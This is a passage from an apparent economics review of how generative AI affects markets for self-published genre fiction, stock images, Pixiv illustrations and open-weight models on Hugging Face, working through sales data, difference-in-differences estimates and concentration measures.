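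The January version had reported a much larger gain, of a quarter to a half, because Reimers and Waldfogel estimated it for a distant future, or steady state, in which every book on sale had been produced under AI-era conditions. They compared a catalog like the 3.6 million ebooks of 2020 to 2022 with catalogs of various sizes whose quality matched that of 2023 to 2025. With no increase in the number of books, surplus fell by 13%. It rose by 21% with the actual increase to 6.7 million books, by 24% with a doubling and by 53% with a tripling.

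That comparison attributed every difference between the two periods to AI, while the later comparison counts only books in which the detector found AI text. The steady-state estimates were also lower by May. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary of the research, gives about 5% for the actual increase and 10% for a tripling.

Conversable Economist accepts that more choice among middling books is a modest gain, provided that people can easily ignore the poor ones, as these estimates assume. Lower star ratings may help them do so, but not with books that nobody has rated.

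### Daily sales of 14,419 novels

Chakrabarty and colleagues used sales data to study the effect on authors more directly. They started with all self-published genre fiction, such as romance, fantasy and crime, released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. They dropped books that had never ranked among Amazon's top 1.5 million sellers, which removed those with practically no sales. They then drew a random sample from the rest, which yielded 14,419 novels with usable sales data. One of the five largest publishers supplied daily sales through June 2026.

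The researchers ran the full text of each novel through Pangram's detector and grouped the novels by the share of passages it flagged as AI-written. Sales and revenue in the table cover pre-orders and the first 90 days after release.

| | No AI text | Light AI text (up to 25%) | Substantial AI text (over 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of titles | 62.9% | 17.1% | 20.0% |
| Share of copies sold | 71.7% | 16.2% | 12.1% |
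| Share of revenue | 72.5% | 16.2% | 11.3% |
| Share of the best-selling 5% of titles | 73% | about 17% | 10% |

The average novel with substantial AI text sold about half as many copies as the average novel with none. The exact cutoff for "substantial" makes little difference. Novels with more than 10% AI text made up 24.9% of titles and 16.1% of sales, and those with more than 50% made up 15.0% of titles and 7.9% of sales.

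The light group probably includes some novels written entirely by people, because one flagged passage moves a book out of the first group. Pangram reports that its detector wrongly flags 0.04% of human-written texts. If that rate applied to each passage, and a novel had 200 passages, about 8% of fully human-written novels would be in the light group.

Novels with substantial AI text went from almost no sales in early 2023 to about 20% of the sample's sales by the second quarter of 2026. Chakrabarty and colleagues also listed the 25 best-ranked sampled novels in each genre every week. By mid-2026, novels with light or substantial AI text held about 40% of those places, and novels with substantial AI text had made up as many as 31% of new arrivals in a single quarter.

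Some of these books are winners by almost any viability threshold. The highest-earning novel with substantial AI text brought in $643,000 from 80,431 sales in its first year. The most successful author name brought in $1.7 million from eight such books in twelve months. Amazon takes its cut from these amounts before paying the author. Publishing in bulk can bring in much less per book. A romance writer known as Coral Hart reportedly released more than 200 novels in a year under 21 pen names and sold about 50,000 copies, or roughly 250 per novel.

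### A catalog that starts from zero

Chakrabarty and colleagues report that the number of released novels in their sample grew 38.3-fold between the first quarters of 2023 and 2026. The number that sold at least one copy in a quarter grew 19.2-fold, but quarterly revenue grew only 8.9-fold. Revenue per selling novel therefore fell 54%.

These figures exaggerate the change, because the sample contains no novels from before January 2023. It covered three months of releases at the end of the first quarter and 39 months three years later. Even if authors had released the same number every month, the total would have grown 13-fold. The rest of the growth came from authors releasing about three times as many novels in an average quarter as in the first.

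Revenue per selling novel can also fall because older novels, which earn less, accumulate in the catalog. Suppose authors release 100 novels every quarter, and each earns $100 in its first quarter and $20 in every later one. In the first quarter, 100 novels earn $100 each. By the thirteenth, 1,300 novels are selling and together earn $34,000, or about $26 each. The average has dropped by 74%, although each new novel earns as much as the first ones did.

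### The first 90 days

Comparing cohorts over the same length of time removes this problem. Chakrabarty and colleagues added up each novel's revenue from pre-orders and its first 90 days on sale, then divided the total by the number of novels that had sold at least one copy. Revenue per novel rose from the 2023 cohort to the 2024 cohort in all three groups, but by 2025 it was lower than in 2023. Over the whole period, it fell in six of eight genres.

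Novels with no AI text also earned less per book in seven of the eight genres, and their lead over AI-assisted novels narrowed. The many poor sellers added by AI therefore don't fully explain the fall in the overall average. This is the best evidence so far of dilution in books, because human-written novels are measured separately, with each one's sales counted over the same length of time.

Whether AI caused the fall is less certain. Human-written novels might have lost sales because readers' tastes shifted or demand for genre fiction weakened. The rise in 2024 is a reason for caution, because AI-assisted novels were already spreading then. The group without AI text may also have changed as some authors left it by starting to use AI. Reimers and Waldfogel found that less successful authors were more likely to do so, which should have raised the average of those who remained and makes the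 fall more striking.

Chakrabarty and colleagues point to the one exception as evidence that AI is responsible. Revenue per human-written novel rose by 35% in the genre that covers fantasy, the supernatural and horror, which AI reached latest and least. A market-wide fall in demand should have affected that genre too, but a single genre can also grow because it comes into fashion. Science fiction also supports this explanation, because AI-assisted novels gained top-25 places especially fast, and revenue per novel rose by 4% overall but fell for novels without AI text.

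The researchers also found that novels with no AI text held about 88% of top-25 places where AI-assisted novels were rarest and 63% where they were most common. This is weaker evidence of harm, because AI-assisted novels will hold more top places wherever there are more of them, even if human-written novels sell as many copies as before.

### Kindle Unlimited

Dilution may be stronger where readers pay by subscription. Kindle Unlimited costs about $12 a month and offered more than five million titles in 2025, including about half of the ebooks that Reimers and Waldfogel sampled. A subscriber who tries an unfamiliar AI-assisted novel spends some time but no extra money. Kindle Unlimited authors also share a royalty pool, as artists on Spotify do.

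Chakrabarty and colleagues compared the genres with the most Kindle Unlimited titles to those with the fewest. In both groups, novels without AI text had a larger share of sales than novels with substantial AI text, but the gap was 8.5 percentage points smaller in the genres with the most Kindle Unlimited titles. The researchers had only eight genres and left out the middle ones, so other differences between genres could explain the result.

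Their data also don't separate Kindle Unlimited reading from purchases. They calculated revenue by multiplying the number of copies by the book's price, but subscribers pay nothing extra to borrow a book, so the figures may be a poor guide to what authors earned from subscriptions. Later data may show a different pattern because Kindle+ has since changed how self-published authors are paid (Grace L., 2026, *Amazon Layoffs Hit Kindle Weeks After Author Pay Overhaul*).

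### Where the two studies differ

Reimers and Waldfogel found no improvement among the 200 most-used books in a category and month, while Chakrabarty and colleagues found AI-assisted novels in about 40% of their top-25 places. Both findings can be true because the first concerns how popular the book at a given rank is, and the second concerns whether its author used AI. If an AI-assisted novel takes 50th place from an equally popular human-written one, the book in 50th place is no more popular than before, but a different author gets the sales.

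The top groups in the two studies also differ in size. Chakrabarty and colleagues ranked only the novels in their sample. If they had sampled one novel in twenty, their top 25 would correspond to roughly the top 500 on Amazon, which includes ranks where Reimers and Waldfogel did find improvement. Reimers and Waldfogel also found that AI-assisted books reached higher levels of use in 2025 than in earlier years.

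The findings on human-written books are harder to reconcile. Reimers and Waldfogel found that use of these books held steady, while Chakrabarty and colleagues found that their revenue fell. The first study covers all kinds of ebooks, including those from traditional publishers, and the second covers only self-published fiction. Reimers and Waldfogel also averaged the logarithms of use, which mostly reflects ordinary books, while the average revenue in the second study depends heavily on best sellers.

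For example, suppose one novel earns $10,000 and 99 others earn $100 each. If the best seller's income halves, average revenue falls by 25%, but the average logarithm falls by only 0.007, as much as it would if every book earned 0.7% less. A loss concentrated among successful self-published novelists could therefore be clear in one study and almost undetectable in the other. These novelists are also the most likely to earn close to a living or more, but neither study counts how many authors earn a living.

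### Market dilution in copyright law

These findings matter in American lawsuits over whether AI companies may train their models on copyrighted books without permission. The companies rely on fair use, a defense that depends partly on how the copying affects the market for the original works. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria suggested that authors could win such cases by showing market dilution, meaning that large numbers of AI-generated books had reduced their sales. The US Copyright Office has endorsed the theory. But the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* offered no adequate evidence of dilution, and Meta won.

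Chakrabarty and colleagues, who include the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, present their results as evidence that was missing. They also found that rare phrases from existing books covered 45.0% of the text in the 50 highest-earning novels with substantial AI text, compared with 37.7% in the 50 highest-earning novels with none. This overlap doesn't prove that an AI model copied any particular book.

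An author who sues would still have to show that the copying caused the loss. Copyright law does not protect authors from competition alone, so sales lost to books made with a model that never used the author's work would not count. The study measures the combined effect of AI-assisted novels, whichever models their makers used. It also covers only self-published genre fiction, where a book is easier to replace with a similar one than a biography based on years of interviews would be.

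## Stock images and illustration sites

The studies of Amazon's ebooks had no similar bookstore unaffected by AI to use as a comparison, so they could not easily separate AI's effect from other changes in the market. Two studies of image sites had better comparisons. One studied a marketplace that barred AI images from some searches, and the other studied a site with both illustrations and comics, when image generators were good at single illustrations but poor at comics. Both found crowding out, whereas Reimers and Waldfogel found that established authors kept up their output of books written without AI.

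### A marketplace with and without AI

Stock images are ready-made pictures that businesses, bloggers and journalists license for their publications. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) examines one of the largest marketplaces for them. In December 2022, the marketplace announced that it would accept AI-generated images if sellers labeled them, and the policy took effect six months later. Because of copyright concerns, it did not accept AI-generated images that show brands or illustrate news.

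The researchers treated each search keyword as a small market. They collected 3.3 million images by about 62,000 artists under 1,841 keywords, including 395 brands such as Starbucks. AI images could not enter the branded markets, so changes there indicate what would have happened in the other markets without AI.

Suppose new images under "tennis ball" rise from 40 to 80 a month, while those under "Starbucks" fall from 40 to 36. Without AI, tennis-ball images would presumably have fallen by a tenth too, to 36. The effect of AI is then the gap between 36 and 80, an increase of 122%. This method is called difference-in-differences, because it subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other. Goldberg and Lam applied it to all the keywords at once:

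$$\ln(Y_{mt}+1) = \beta D_{mt} + a_m + b_t + \varepsilon_{mt}$$

Here *Y* is the number of images, artists or sales in market *m* and month *t*, and *D* is 1 where and when the site allowed AI images and 0 otherwise. The term *a* accounts for lasting differences between keywords, *b* accounts for changes that affect the whole site, and *ε* is the unexplained remainder. A coefficient *β* corresponds to a change of roughly *e*<sup>β</sup> − 1. For sales it was 0.39, an increase of 48%. The paper's introduction gives the increase as 39%, which is apparently the coefficient misread as a percentage, and Waikar (2025) repeats that figure in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*.

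*Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026) gives newer estimates from the same project. The table shows them beside the 2025 results, converted from the coefficients.

| Effect of allowing AI images | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +119% | +136% |
| Active artists | +89% | +47% |
| Sales | +48% | +82% |
| New images without AI | −20% | −15% |
| Artists making images without AI | −22% | −29% |
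| Sales of images without AI | −32% | −28% |

The two versions give the same direction for every effect, but they differ on the average artist's sales. Dividing sales by the number of artists gives a fall of about 22% in the 2025 version and a rise of about 24% in the 2026 version. The results for images made without AI are much closer. In both versions, sales of these images fell by a larger percentage than the number of images did, so sales per image fell about 15%.

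The branded keywords are an imperfect comparison because the same artists and buyers use the whole site. The method would exaggerate the fall in images made without AI if artists switched from images of tennis balls to images of Starbucks cups, and would understate it if discouraged artists left the site altogether. When Goldberg and Lam gave more weight to branded keywords whose images were unlike those in the markets open to AI, the estimated fall was 13% instead of 20%.

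### How much of the growth was new

The marketplace's total sales grew, unlike the total use of new iPhone apps. The 2026 estimates imply that for every 100 sales there would have been without AI images, there were 182, of which 110 were sales of AI images and 72 were sales of images made without AI. About a quarter of the AI sales (28 of 110) therefore replaced other sales, and the rest were additional.

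The share of AI sales that replaced other sales is uncertain, because the researchers could see only whether an image had ever sold, not when or how often. Their main 2025 estimate assumed that every sold image had sold in its first month, which implies that 40% of AI sales replaced other sales. When they instead spread sales over later months, the estimated rise in total sales was only 13%, and more than 70% of AI sales replaced other sales. Sales of images made without AI fell by about a third under both assumptions.

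Goldberg and Lam use a simple model to explain how a site can sell more in total while each image sells less. Buyers first decide whether to search the site, and those who do look at one image at random. The share of potential buyers who search is

$$\text{share who search} = \bar\rho + \beta m$$

where *ρ̄* is the average chance that an image suits the buyer, *m* is the share of potential sellers who are active, and *β* (a different quantity from the coefficient above) measures how much buyers value a large selection. Suppose *β* is 0.5, and AI doubles the number of sellers without driving any human sellers out.

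| | Human images only | AI images equally good | AI images much worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active sellers (*m*) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Average chance that an image suits | 25% | 25% | 15% |
| Potential buyers who search | 45% | 65% | 55% |
| Sales per 100 potential buyers | 11.3 | 16.3 | 8.3 |
| Sales of human images | 11.3 | 8.1 | 6.9 |

When the AI images are as good as the human ones, the larger selection attracts more buyers and sales rise by 44%, but human sellers lose 28%. When most AI images are useless, the larger selection still attracts more buyers, but so many of them come across an unsuitable image that total sales fall, and human sellers lose in this case too.

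The marketplace looks more like the first case. Goldberg and Lam trained a program on images from before the change to predict which ones would sell. Given one sold and one unsold image, it rates the sold one higher about 72% of the time. In the 2026 version of their paper, this measure of quality rose by 10% for all new images and by 2% for those made without AI, which suggests that weaker artists left. However, the program may misjudge AI images because it was trained only on older ones.

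The growth was strongest in small markets, as one would expect from the long-tail argument. In the 2025 version, sales rose by 63% under keywords with fewer images than the median and by 35% under those with more. Sales of images made without AI fell less in the smaller markets (23%) than in the larger ones (38%), although the introduction to that version describes niche markets as particularly at risk of tipping to AI.

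The researchers have become more cautious in their claims about variety, which they measured by converting each image into about a thousand numbers so that similar images lie close together. In 2025, they reported that AI images appeared in new areas and made the selection more varied. In the 2026 version, they add that AI images are heavily concentrated in a few areas, which may limit their value, and that artists working without AI have moved into niches. Bar-Isaac and colleagues' model of search predicts a similar move by middling firms when they can no longer keep a general audience.

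### Artists who left early

Many artists stopped uploading before the marketplace's AI policy took effect. The number of artists making images without AI fell by 16% in the six months after the announcement. That is most of the 22% fall that the 2025 version reports for the later period. Competition from AI images already on sale cannot explain much of the early fall. Some artists may have expected to lose buyers, and others may have objected to the policy.

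*Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* provides evidence from two Chinese sites for the second explanation. Artists became less active on Lofter after it launched an AI image generator, and more active on Graffiti Kingdom after it banned AI-generated art. The researchers attribute both changes mainly to what artists inferred from the policies about each site's commitment to human work.

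Sales are therefore better evidence of crowding out than the number of artists. The share of new non-AI images that sold fell by 1.8 percentage points in the first six months and by 5.6 points once AI images could compete. Another weakness of counting artists is that the number also falls when someone switches to AI and keeps selling.

### Human illustrators on Pixiv

Pixiv is the largest site for art in the style of Japanese comics and animation. Users bookmark pictures to add them to a personal collection, and the site records when each bookmark was made. These bookmarks measure attention more directly than any of the data in the cases so far. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) uses these records to examine what happened after October 3, 2022, when the company behind NovelAI launched an image generator that was unusually good at this style and cost as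 little as $10 a month.

By November, AI had produced about 22% of new illustrations but only 4% of new comics. A comic has to show the same character with the same hair and clothes in every panel, which the generator could not reliably do. The researchers therefore compared illustrators with comic artists, much as Goldberg and Lam compared ordinary keywords with branded ones.

Most of the AI images came from newcomers. Fewer than 0.5% of the roughly 735,000 established artists switched mainly to AI, although some may have used it for sketches without saying so. Newcomers who used AI to make illustrations posted about 15 pictures a month, while established illustrators posted fewer than two.

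Uploads by established illustrators fell by 10.1% relative to those by comic artists over the next six months. Bookmarks per illustration fell much more, by 28.5% to 32.4% depending on the method.

If total bookmarks had stayed fixed and each AI image had received as many as a human one, human illustrations would have lost about 22% of their bookmarks. The larger measured fall may come partly from the comparison with comics. For example, if bookmarks fell by 20% for illustrations and rose by 14% for comics, perhaps because some users switched, the method would give a fall of 30%. Bookmarks for the two groups had also diverged in the two months before the launch, and Kim and colleagues attribute the August gap to an unusually large comics fair.

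Kim and colleagues also report a larger fall in uploads, of 14.3%, among commercial illustrators, whose posts mostly linked to sites where artists can earn money. This result depends heavily on the use of comic artists as the comparison group. Commercial comic artists' uploads rose by about 12% relative to those of other comic artists, and the method assumes that commercial illustrators' uploads would have risen in the same way without AI. Relative to other illustrators, commercial illustrators' uploads rose by about 6%.

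### Characters that AI users favored

Much of the art on Pixiv shows characters from existing games, comics or shows, and AI users favored some franchises far more than others. For each franchise, Kim and colleagues divided the monthly number of AI illustrations after the launch by the monthly number of all illustrations before it. The ratio was highest for the video game *Genshin Impact* and close to zero for the comic series *Jujutsu Kaisen*.

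Human illustrations lost more bookmarks in the franchises with more AI images. Raising the ratio from 0.1 to 0.5 would cut bookmarks per post by an estimated further 38%, but uploads by only about 6%. The effect on uploads just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Most illustrators apparently kept drawing for a smaller audience, perhaps because few depended on drawing for income.

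This is stronger evidence of competition than the average fall across the site. A general dislike of Pixiv's tolerance of AI would not obviously drive viewers away from *Genshin Impact* more than from *Jujutsu Kaisen*. A franchise that was going out of fashion should have lost bookmarks for its comics too, and the method accounts for that.

Illustrators also changed what they drew. Before the launch, the most crowded tags made up about a fifth of the labels used by the 15% of illustrators who relied most on descriptive tags that AI users favored, such as those for a character's appearance. That share fell by about 2 percentage points after the launch, while other illustrators used such tags slightly more. Some of this change may have happened anyway, because people selected for relying heavily on certain subjects often move on to others.

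Illustrators whose franchises had the most AI images began drawing for more franchises, adding an average of 0.06 a month compared with other illustrators. That is equivalent to one in 17 taking up an extra franchise. Kim and colleagues interpret this as hedging, since AI users are less likely to crowd all of an artist's subjects at once if the artist has more of them.

### Concentration among sellers

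Of the two studies, only Goldberg and Lam's measures how success is spread across artists. In an appendix to the 2025 version, they calculated the HHI of artists' sales within each keyword over twelve months. It averaged about 0.12, and allowing AI images did not measurably change it. AI brought more sellers and more sales without a clear shift towards the largest sellers.

Among images without AI, the HHI rose by 0.054, compared with an average of about 0.14. Seven equal sellers would produce an HHI of 0.14, and about five would produce 0.19. Fewer sellers can explain much of this increase. If 22% of seven equal sellers left, the HHI would rise by about 0.04 even if the remaining sellers stayed equal. If only artists with hardly any sales had left, the HHI would barely have changed, so Goldberg and Lam infer that some who left had a substantial share of their market.

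These figures could miss a superstar effect. The researchers count an image once whether it sold once or a thousand times, so they cannot tell whether a few images became hits. They also measure concentration separately for each keyword, so ten keywords with ten different leading sellers could have the same average HHI as ten keywords led by one large firm. Neither study reports a top share or a Gini coefficient for artists.

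Kim and colleagues do not report an HHI either, but their averages show how unevenly attention was spread across pictures. If *v* is the standard deviation divided by the mean, the HHI of *N* products is

$$\text{HHI} = \frac{1+v^2}{N}$$

Non-AI illustrations by established artists averaged 29.3 bookmarks a month, with a standard deviation of 244.6, so *v* is about 8.3. This is as concentrated as if all the bookmarks had been divided equally among one picture in every 70. Much of this inequality arises because the data include old pictures, which rarely gain new bookmarks. The value of *v* also covers the whole period, so it cannot show whether AI changed how attention was divided.

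In the study, uploads fell by about 15% among the 1% of illustrators who had posted most often and rose by about 7% among the less active half. This spread uploads more evenly, but an artist who posts often isn't necessarily popular.

### Buying a picture or following an artist

A journalist who needs a photo of someone filling up a car for an article about gas prices can scroll through hundreds of previews and judge each one at a glance. Who took the photo hardly matters, and the journalist may never license another by the same person. In Adler's theory, talking with friends about an artist helps to sustain the artist's fame, but it doesn't make a stock photo more useful to the journalist.

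Popularity can make a stock image less appealing to buyers. Goldberg and Lam write that buyers prefer unused pictures, partly because new pictures help buyers' web pages rank higher in search results. This limits cumulative advantage for a single image, although its maker may still benefit from past success. Sellers on the site believe that its search ranking reflects an artist's overall record.

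Fame doesn't raise an artist's prices either, because the marketplace charges the same for almost every image. In the researchers' example, a customer pays $30 a month for ten images, and the artist receives about $1 for each one. To make $1,000 a month, enough for a worthwhile side business, an artist has to license 1,000 images. Before AI, 24% of new images in ordinary markets sold. If each sold once, the artist would need to make about 4,200 new images a month. After a fall of 5 percentage points in that share, the artist would need about 5,300. Few people could make that many without AI, so most artists would need images that keep selling for months. The study has no data on artists' incomes, so the number of winners is unknown.

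Fame should matter more on Pixiv than on a stock site. A Pixiv user who follows an artist wants that artist's next picture, and an equally good one by a newcomer isn't a substitute. Followers can pay a monthly fee for extra work or request a drawing. Pixiv also makes popularity visible, with tags for pictures that have passed a certain number of bookmarks and a paid option to sort by popularity.

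But many Pixiv users may follow a character more than an artist. If most bookmarks came from people loyal to particular artists, human artists should have lost few bookmarks when many AI pictures of the same character appeared. The large losses in the most crowded franchises suggest that many viewers wanted a good picture of that character and cared less who drew it. These viewers behave more like the journalist. An artist could lose bookmarks and still keep every paying subscriber, but Kim and colleagues could not see what artists earned.

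Customers who order custom pictures fall between the two. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023) examined such orders after the launch of the same NovelAI generator. It found that AI mainly affected cheap orders and did not replace established artists, though image generators have improved considerably since then.

Some stock sites now use human authorship as a selling point. iStock promises that people made every image in its library, but it also encourages customers to alter those images with AI (Juniper, 2026, *“Always AI-free” says iStock*). The promise may protect human photographers as a group from AI competitors on the site, but it gives buyers no reason to return to any particular photographer.

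## Open-weight models on Hugging Face

Image generators are products too, and thousands of people publish their own versions. Many use Hugging Face, where anyone can upload an AI model for others to download and run for free. According to Hugging Face (2026), the site reached 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025, both nearly double the year before.

### Making a model out of another model

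A model consists mainly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts until the model's output is useful. A large model has billions of parameters, and training such a model from scratch takes an enormous amount of computing power. People without that much can start from a base model, which someone else has already trained.

Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a smaller set of examples, such as legal questions with good answers. Full fine-tuning can change every parameter, so the result is as large as the original. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that changes the output but leaves the base model's own parameters alone. The best-known kind, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices (tables of numbers) to a large matrix *W* in the base model:

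$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* has *d* rows and *d* columns, it contains *d*² parameters. *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *d* columns, so together they contain 2*dr*. With *d* = 4,096 and *r* = 8, that is 65,536 parameters instead of 16.8 million, or 0.4% as many. One person can often train an adapter on a single graphics card.

Quantization stores each parameter less precisely to save memory. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, small enough for many laptops. Output quality usually drops a little. Quantizing a model often requires no further training, only a conversion program.

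Longpre and colleagues say adapters have dramatically lowered the barrier to taking part, although they don't estimate the savings. Many makers also seem to put in little effort, judging by their models' descriptions. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, examined 1.86 million models and found that derived models had descriptions about half as long as those of the models they came from. About 30% of derived models had descriptions with wording such as "automatically generated". Entry has become cheaper mostly for derived models, since a large base model is still expensive to train.

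### Five years of downloads

Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, had access to the site's internal download records from June 2020 to August 2025. These records count each user at most once a day per model, so a company server that fetches a model every ten minutes adds one download a day instead of 144. A user who fetches a model on ten different days still counts ten times, which is reasonable because returning to a model is a sign of real use.

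The daily limit doesn't filter out downloads by a program that fetches the same model once a day for years, so the comparisons over time leave out downloads made more than a year after a model's creation. The researchers reasoned that a better or more efficient model usually appears within that year, and that later downloads come increasingly from old software that nobody has updated.

The next table groups the site's 1.88 million models by popularity, without the one-year limit. The averages are calculated from the study's total of 2.2 billion downloads.

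| | Models | Share of models | Share of downloads | Average downloads per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the weekly top 200 at least once | 2,875 | 0.15% | 49.6% | about 390,000 |
| Other models with at least 200 downloads | about 848,000 | 45% | 48.0% | about 1,300 |
| Fewer than 200 downloads | about 1.03 million | 55% | 2.4% | about 50 |

Hugging Face misreads the 49.6% by attributing it to the 200 most-downloaded models. The researchers took the top 200 for each of 265 weeks, or 53,000 places. Since 2,875 different models filled those places, the average model spent about 18 weeks in the top 200.

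If a model needs 200 downloads to count as viable, 851,000 models, or 45%, are winners. This threshold is low, since an automated test that downloads a model once a day would take it past 200 in under seven months. But models from the summer of 2025 had only a few weeks to reach it. Longpre and colleagues also had no data on deleted or private models, so the share of all models ever uploaded that passed 200 downloads is probably below 45%.

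### Concentration fell, then rose

Before late 2022, the 100 largest developers had over 90% of downloads. Google, Meta and OpenAI alone had between 40% and 60%. About three-quarters of downloads went to models, such as Google's BERT, that classify text or convert it into numbers for a search engine.

The release of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, in 2022 changed this. Image generators of its type rose from less than 1% of downloads to 20% within a year. Hobbyists published adapters for particular art styles, and developers outside the top 20 increased their share of downloads from about 20% to over half. Among the most popular models, companies' share of downloads fell from 69% before 2023 to 37% in 2025, while individual users' share rose from 17% to 39%.

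The HHI for developers also fell, from probably about 0.3 in 2021 to about 0.05 for models created in the year to August 2025. The later figure is based on the shares of the ten largest uploaders. Longpre and colleagues report 0.6 for developers in 2021, but they seem to have swapped the figures for developers and countries, since 0.6 is too high for a market where the three leading developers had at most 60% between them.

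Cheap adaptation therefore coincided with much lower concentration, which is evidence against any simple rule that cheaper production favors the leading developers. But the old leaders may not have lost any users. Suppose Google has 50 of 100 downloads when everyone wants text models, and other developers then gain 100 downloads for image models. Google's share drops to 25%, even though it still has 50 downloads.

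The one-year limit may exaggerate the fall in concentration. Hugging Face began recording creation dates in March 2022 and gave every older model that month's date, as Laufer and colleagues explain. BERT, which people were already sharing in 2019, has 2.9% of all downloads in Longpre and colleagues' one-year data, so they seem to have used these dates. If so, BERT and the other older models counted as new until March 2023 and then dropped out of the data together. This can't explain the whole decline, because concentration fell most steeply in early 2024. Longpre and colleagues also found the same general pattern with a six-month limit and with no limit.

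Concentration rose again in 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January. DeepSeek and Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, accounted for 14% of downloads of models from the latest year. Adapting a model hadn't become harder, so the cost of adaptation can't explain both the fall and the rise. A more likely cause of the rise is that a few companies released much better base models. Longpre and colleagues describe a cycle in which a new technology first spreads downloads among many developers, who then lose share to the leaders of the next technology. Only one full cycle has been recorded, so their account is more a description than a tested theory.

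A similar result is possible in Weeds's model, where cheaper production for amateurs can also enlarge the leading studios. Hobbyists with adapters resemble the amateurs, and DeepSeek and Alibaba resemble the studios. But the model doesn't predict that the leaders will first lose share for two years, as they did on Hugging Face.

### Crediting the base model

If a hobbyist fine-tunes a Qwen model and a thousand people download the result, the downloads could count for the hobbyist or for Alibaba. Either choice can make the market look more concentrated, depending on who made the derived models. The table gives two hypothetical markets with 100 downloads each.

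| | HHI, crediting the uploader | HHI, crediting the base model's maker |
|---|---|---|
| One company's model has 40 downloads, and ten hobbyists' versions of it have 6 each | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Four companies' models have 10 each, and one group's copies of the four have 15 each | 0.40 | 0.25 |

In the first market, crediting the uploader hides that everyone depends on one company. In the second, it makes one group look dominant even though users run four companies' models equally.

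When Longpre and colleagues measured the growth of developers outside the top 20, they credited each download to the developer of the base model. They found the base model by following the recorded links from each model to its parent until they reached one with no known parent. If a model combined several parents, they followed only the first one listed. The rise from 20% to over half therefore does not come only from crediting hobbyists with downloads of their copies of companies' models.

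The small developers' share could still be too high. If a model has no recorded parent, its downloads are counted as its own, and the researchers say their data on parents covers only the 2,875 popular models. Many fine-tuned models outside that group may therefore have been counted as original work. The researchers don't report the trend without crediting base models, so the size of the effect of crediting them is unknown.

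Laufer and colleagues drew family trees that show how makers build on one another's models. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants over five generations. Thirteen quantized copies and five fine-tuned versions came directly from the base model, and only two of these 18 had descendants of their own. Most families are broad and shallow like this, though a few lines run to almost 40 generations.

Across the whole site, 191,072 models were recorded as fine-tuned from a parent model. For about 79% of them, the parent was not itself recorded as fine-tuned from another model. The researchers counted 119.8 million pairs of models with the same parent, so the average fine-tuned model shared its parent with about 1,250 others. Those pairs are about 0.66% of all possible pairs, so the HHI of parents is about 0.007, roughly what it would be if 150 parents had equal numbers of fine-tuned models.

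Parent models are less concentrated than the companies that develop them. Laufer and colleagues treat different sizes of the same Qwen release as separate families, and they miss any link between models that a maker didn't record. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) groups language models by developer. By that measure, Qwen's share of newly derived models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's peaked at 44% in August 2024 and fell to 11% by February 2026. The February 2026 shares imply an HHI of at least 0.49 among the developers of base models.

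So thousands of people can publish their own language models while most of them build on one company's work. But these figures count models, and a derived model needed only six downloads to be included. They measure which models developers chose to adapt, and people may run different ones.

### Groups that repackage models

In the latest year of Longpre and colleagues' data, lmstudio-community had more downloads than any other developer, including DeepSeek and Qwen. It converts other developers' models for LM Studio, a program that runs them on a personal computer. The table shows the largest uploaders of models created in the year to August 2025.

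| Uploader | Share of downloads | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| lmstudio-community | 16.4% | Converts language models for personal computers |
| DeepSeek | 9.6% | Trains base models |
| comfy | 5.4% | Prepares image and video models for the program ComfyUI |
| Qwen | 4.6% | Trains base models |
| mlx-community (eighth) | 2.6% | Converts models for Apple's chips |

The three repackaging groups together had 24% of downloads. Demand for their work grew as models became too large for ordinary computers. The mean size of downloaded models rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, although the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. Among popular models, quantized versions rose from 1.1% of downloads in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025.

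Seven of the ten most-downloaded recent models are copies, conversions or components of existing models, and the other three all came from DeepSeek. Two of the seven are copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, and they had 3.5% of downloads. They counted as recent because another account had uploaded the files again, so the one-year limit doesn't always exclude old models.

Converting a model is about the cheapest way to enter this market, and two careful conversions of the same model can be almost identical. Yet one group took a sixth of the downloads. One likely reason is that LM Studio users find the group's versions through the program itself. Another is that users who trust one group don't have to compare dozens of nearly identical files. When quality differs so little, being easy to find in a popular program can matter more than the work of making the product.

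Repackaging can also help base-model developers by bringing their models to people who couldn't otherwise run them. A developer that wants its model widely used loses little when someone else's upload gets the downloads. The established groups are a bigger concern for a hobbyist who makes a slightly better conversion.

### The leaders in 2026

Qwen's lead among language models has grown since those records ended. Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 of the main open language models and found that Qwen had 153.6 million downloads in February 2026, compared with 71.2 million for eight other leading developers combined. Qwen's release of a new version that month may have raised its total, but it had also led the same kind of comparison in December. Much of the lead comes from small models. Six Qwen models with at most about 8 billion parameters had as many downloads in February as six rival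 organizations together.

By August, developers had published 151,448 models derived from Qwen and 82,506 derived from Google's models, according to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. Unsloth, an account that publishes quantized models and versions ready for fine-tuning, ranked third. Many of its models are based on Qwen, so this is another case of a repackager appearing as a separate leader.

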